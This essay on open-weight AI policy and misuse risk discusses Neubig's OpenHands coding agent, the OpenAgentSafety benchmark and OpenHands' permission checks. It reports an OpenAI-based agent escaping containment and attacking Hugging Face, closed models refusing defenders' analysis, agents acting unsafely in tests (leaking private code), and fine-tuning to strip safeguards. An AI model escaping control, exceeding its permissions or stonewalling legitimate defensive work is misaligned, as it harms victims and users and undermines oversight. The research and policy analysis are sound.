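Removing a model's safeguards takes a little more training. Developers teach a model to refuse by giving it examples, and a user can fine-tune it on examples of the opposite. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, points out that if a developer trains a model not to hack, anybody can download it and "retrain the AI to hack all day long". According to Tech Policy Press, removing safeguards sometimes takes only minutes, and fine-tuning can strip them from closed models too. But the developer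 of a closed model normally runs the fine-tuning on its own servers, so it has a chance to notice and stop the attempt.

Even the companies that campaign for open weights accept part of the concern about misuse. In Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), the signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

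The strong debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, prompted that letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using such models. Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

Anthropic published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

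Amodei was most worried about authoritarian governments building the most powerful models, whether or not they released the weights. His second concern was misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, for which he thought open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones. He asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

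Testing before release is especially sensible for open weights, since the developer only gets one chance. But Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that fails. Alexander, who calls the statement ambiguous, says the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Amodei's praise for harmless models would not cover those. If a failed test means no release, the policy could end up banning the strongest open models one at a time. Anthropic would probably gain from that, although its own models would have to pass the same tests.

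### Why defenders want open models

The signatories of the July letter argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. They also think that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because someone might breach a developer's systems, or a model might fail in a way that outsiders can't detect.

They had a good example from earlier that month, when an agent built with OpenAI's closed technology escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse data from the attack with leading closed American models, but they refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

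This is evidence for openness, but OpenAI's response suggests another solution. It brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted users access to its models for security work. If closed labs vetted enough defenders in advance, those defenders could have strong models without criminals getting the same ones. But labs will probably vet large companies first, so a small hospital or a few volunteers who maintain widely used software may not have access when they need help.

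Equal access doesn't always favour the defender either. In biology, Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Software companies can often release a fix within days. An argument for open models that works for software may therefore fail for biology, and the letter does not make this distinction.

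*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course: openness where the risks are manageable, safeguards, rules on how people use models, and spending to help society cope with attacks. Much of this depends on how large the risks are, which is hard to measure.

### What does a release add?

The usual measure of misuse risk is marginal risk, the harm that an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. Suppose criminals would break into 100 companies a year with the tools they have, and 120 if a developer openly released a new model. The release adds 20 break-ins, even if the criminals use the new model for all 120. If defenders use the same model to prevent 30 break-ins, the release does more good than harm.

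How risky a new model appears depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models after concluding that they were no more dangerous than existing ones, a standard that CFG, a European think tank, calls a moving target. If ten successive releases each add 5% to the number of break-ins, each may look acceptable beside the last, but together they raise the total by 63%. Each release also makes the next one look safer. CFG notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

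In June 2026 Lambert was fairly relaxed about these risks. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) argued that transparency mostly makes open models safer, because more people can find and fix their faults, though they thought models that reach frontier capabilities were worth monitoring. They quoted the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The saying suits agent frameworks better than models, since nobody can read a model's weights line by line, and a criminal can ignore a corrected version.

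Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed people in April 2026. He reasoned that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had since reached a similar level, and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. A wave of disclosures of serious software flaws followed. In a post of 30 October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his claim but added "I'm nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry maintains its software. He also noted that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in an attack.

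A month is a short time for such a test. Victims often discover an attack late, and many would rather not publicise it. The disclosures are also ambiguous, because a flaw that becomes public may be one that a defender found first. (Lambert has a stake too, since his publication, Interconnects AI, later signed the July letter.)

In early November, companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit them at a matching rate (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported more direct evidence, "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin,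 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

Critics of open weights can fairly point to this as evidence that attackers are using open models. But the agency also said that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which is close to Lambert's prediction of an acceleration rather than a sudden jump. The illegal resellers matter too, because criminals who can buy stolen access to closed models have less need of open ones. The published account doesn't break the attacks down by type of model, so we can't tell from it how many would have happened without open models.

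The agency's mention of frameworks is relevant to Neubig because his project, OpenHands, is also software built around a model. Those frameworks were built for authorised security testing, whereas OpenHands is a general coding agent, so the report is not evidence against his project. But it suggests that the software around a model can contribute to misuse, and that restricting weights alone would not prevent all misuse.

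Developers can also try to make an open model less dangerous before they release it. In his July statement, Amodei said there might be promising ways to do this and mentioned recent research by Anthropic and AE Studio. One simple precaution would be to leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data.

Leaving material out of the training data should be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because a user would have to find the missing data and train the model on it. But it may not make the model much worse at hacking, since much of what hacking requires is probably ordinary coding skill. This is awkward for anyone who, like Neubig, wants strong open models for programming, because a model that can find and fix a bug in unfamiliar software can already do much of what an attacker needs.

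Alexander favors waiting. He thinks open weights will probably prove unsustainable, but he expects smaller disasters to come before larger ones and governments to react in time. He admits that this could fail with bioterrorism, since attempts are so rare that AI might improve a great deal between them.

### What Neubig has said about risk

The closest thing to a statement from Neubig on misuse is the ethics section of the 2024 OpenHands paper, which he advised on and edited. Wang and colleagues write there that agents could raise productivity but also pose significant "security risks to society" as they improve and people use them more widely. They hope OpenHands will reduce these risks by making it easier to test agents before wide use, keeping people involved in the agents' work, and giving researchers everywhere good agents to study.

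He shares responsibility for that passage with 23 other authors, and it is about agents in general. It doesn't address whether some models are too dangerous to release or what governments should do. His argument about access and power doesn't settle these questions either. When Neubig said that powerful tools should not be restricted to a certain set of people, he was talking about helping ordinary people use AI, at a time when models were much weaker. The remark sounds like an objection to giving only vetted defenders the best hacking models, but it would be unfair to treat it as his policy on cyberweapons.

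In September 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models, asked the governor to veto it. One copy of their *Open Letter* has 228 signatures, including those of several professors who work on language models, but not Neubig's. Anyone could sign through an online form, and at least four people appear twice, so the list is not a careful survey of the field. Neubig's absence is weak evidence of his views, since he may have supported the bill, opposed it without signing, or never seen the letter. He also worked in Pennsylvania, where a California bill was a less pressing concern.

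OpenHands is missing from a later copy of the July 2026 letter on open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). That copy lists more than 200 organisations, including Cognition, the maker of Devin, and the open-source coding agents Cline and OpenCode. Only organisations signed, so the absence of Neubig's name is not evidence of his view of the letter. OpenHands might have disagreed with it, but might equally have missed the request to sign. Signing is also a weak guide to how open a company is, since OpenAI and Google both signed.

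### How often do agents behave unsafely?

Neubig's research is more informative than the letters. He and six co-authors wrote *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), which tests how agents behave when a task gives them the chance to do harm. Schmidt Sciences supported the work and also funds Neubig's joint project with Maarten Sap, one of the co-authors.

The researchers wrote 80 tasks by hand, used GPT-4o to produce variations, and checked all 356 resulting tasks themselves. The agent runs in the usual OpenHands sandbox, to which the researchers added local copies of workplace websites. It can also exchange messages with simulated colleagues and customers. The tasks cover eight kinds of risk, such as data loss, privacy breaches and financial loss. In some tasks, the user means well but the agent could finish the job in an easy, unsafe way. In others, a colleague tries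 to manipulate the agent, or the user openly asks for something harmful.

A program checks the result for damage, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. GPT-4.1 also reads the record of the agent's actions, so the researchers can count failed attempts. It judged that agents behaved unsafely in 49% of risky tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% with o3-mini. These percentages leave out the 35 to 49% of tasks in which the agent got stuck before reaching the dangerous part. They are probably too low, since two human experts who reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's runs found far more unsafe behaviour than GPT-4.1 did.

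Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested seven models, and give these figures for five of them:

| Model | Weights | Unsafe in risky tasks overall | Unsafe when the user was malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Closed | 51% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 62% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 63% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 66% | 65% |
| o3-mini | Closed | 73% | 81% |

Of these models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 best resisted malicious users, but it behaved unsafely in 86% of tasks where the user meant well. Learning to refuse obviously bad requests did not help it detect when an innocent one was about to cause harm. In one task, several models made a company's private code public because a fired employee asked them to.

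The malicious-user results do concern misuse. DeepSeek-V3 did almost as well as the best closed model, while DeepSeek-R1, also open-weight and from the same developer, did twice as badly. So open weights alone did not make a model more likely to help malicious users. But the researchers tested every model as its developer had released it. A malicious user can first train away DeepSeek-V3's refusals, and its 33% result would then mean very little. All seven models are also old by now, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

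*OpenAgentSafety* is still a good example of the research benefit that the OpenHands team hoped for in 2024. Because the framework was open, *OpenAgentSafety* could add a messaging tool to the agent and run seven models through the same software. This did not require open weights, since five of the models were closed.

### Asking before acting

OpenHands has its own safety features. In the paper on its Software Agent SDK, the toolkit under the current version of the agent, Wang and colleagues describe a check before each action. A security analyser rates the action as low, medium, high or unknown risk, and a confirmation policy then determines whether the agent must ask the user for approval. If it must, the agent waits for an answer, and if the user refuses, it can look for a safer way to do the job.

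If the payroll company's agent tries to fix the double-tax bug by deleting a table of old tax records, the analyser should rate this as high risk, and the engineer can say no. But the standard analyser relies on the agent's own model for the rating. If that model misjudges how important the records are, it may well rate the deletion as low risk.

OpenHands has since added other checks. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes fixed rules that catch certain dangerous commands, including catastrophic deletions, however the model rates them. When several analysers disagree, OpenHands can use the highest risk rating, and it treats an analyser's failure as high risk. It also marks text from a code repository as untrusted, in case someone has hidden instructions for the agent there.

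These checks matter more than they would have in 2024, when the agent always ran in a sandbox. The SDK makes the sandbox optional, and by default the agent works directly on the user's machine. Wang and colleagues made the change for practical reasons, such as crashes that left the agent and its sandbox out of sync, but a bad command can now do more damage if the user doesn't turn the sandbox on.

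These safeguards protect users from their own agents, but they do little to stop a user who wants to harm others. Someone planning an attack could approve the dangerous actions or choose the setting under which the agent never asks. They could also delete the checks from their copy, which the MIT licence allows. OpenHands could not prevent people from removing the checks without giving up the freedom to modify the software, which is a large part of the reason for making it open.

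When a malicious user runs an open framework with a closed model, the model's provider can still refuse requests, notice a pattern and close the account. Nobody can do this if the user runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Neubig's case for open frameworks is therefore easier to defend against concerns about misuse than his appeal for strong open coding models. He made that appeal in December 2024, when such models were much worse at finding software flaws, and has not said publicly whether their progress since then has changed his mind.
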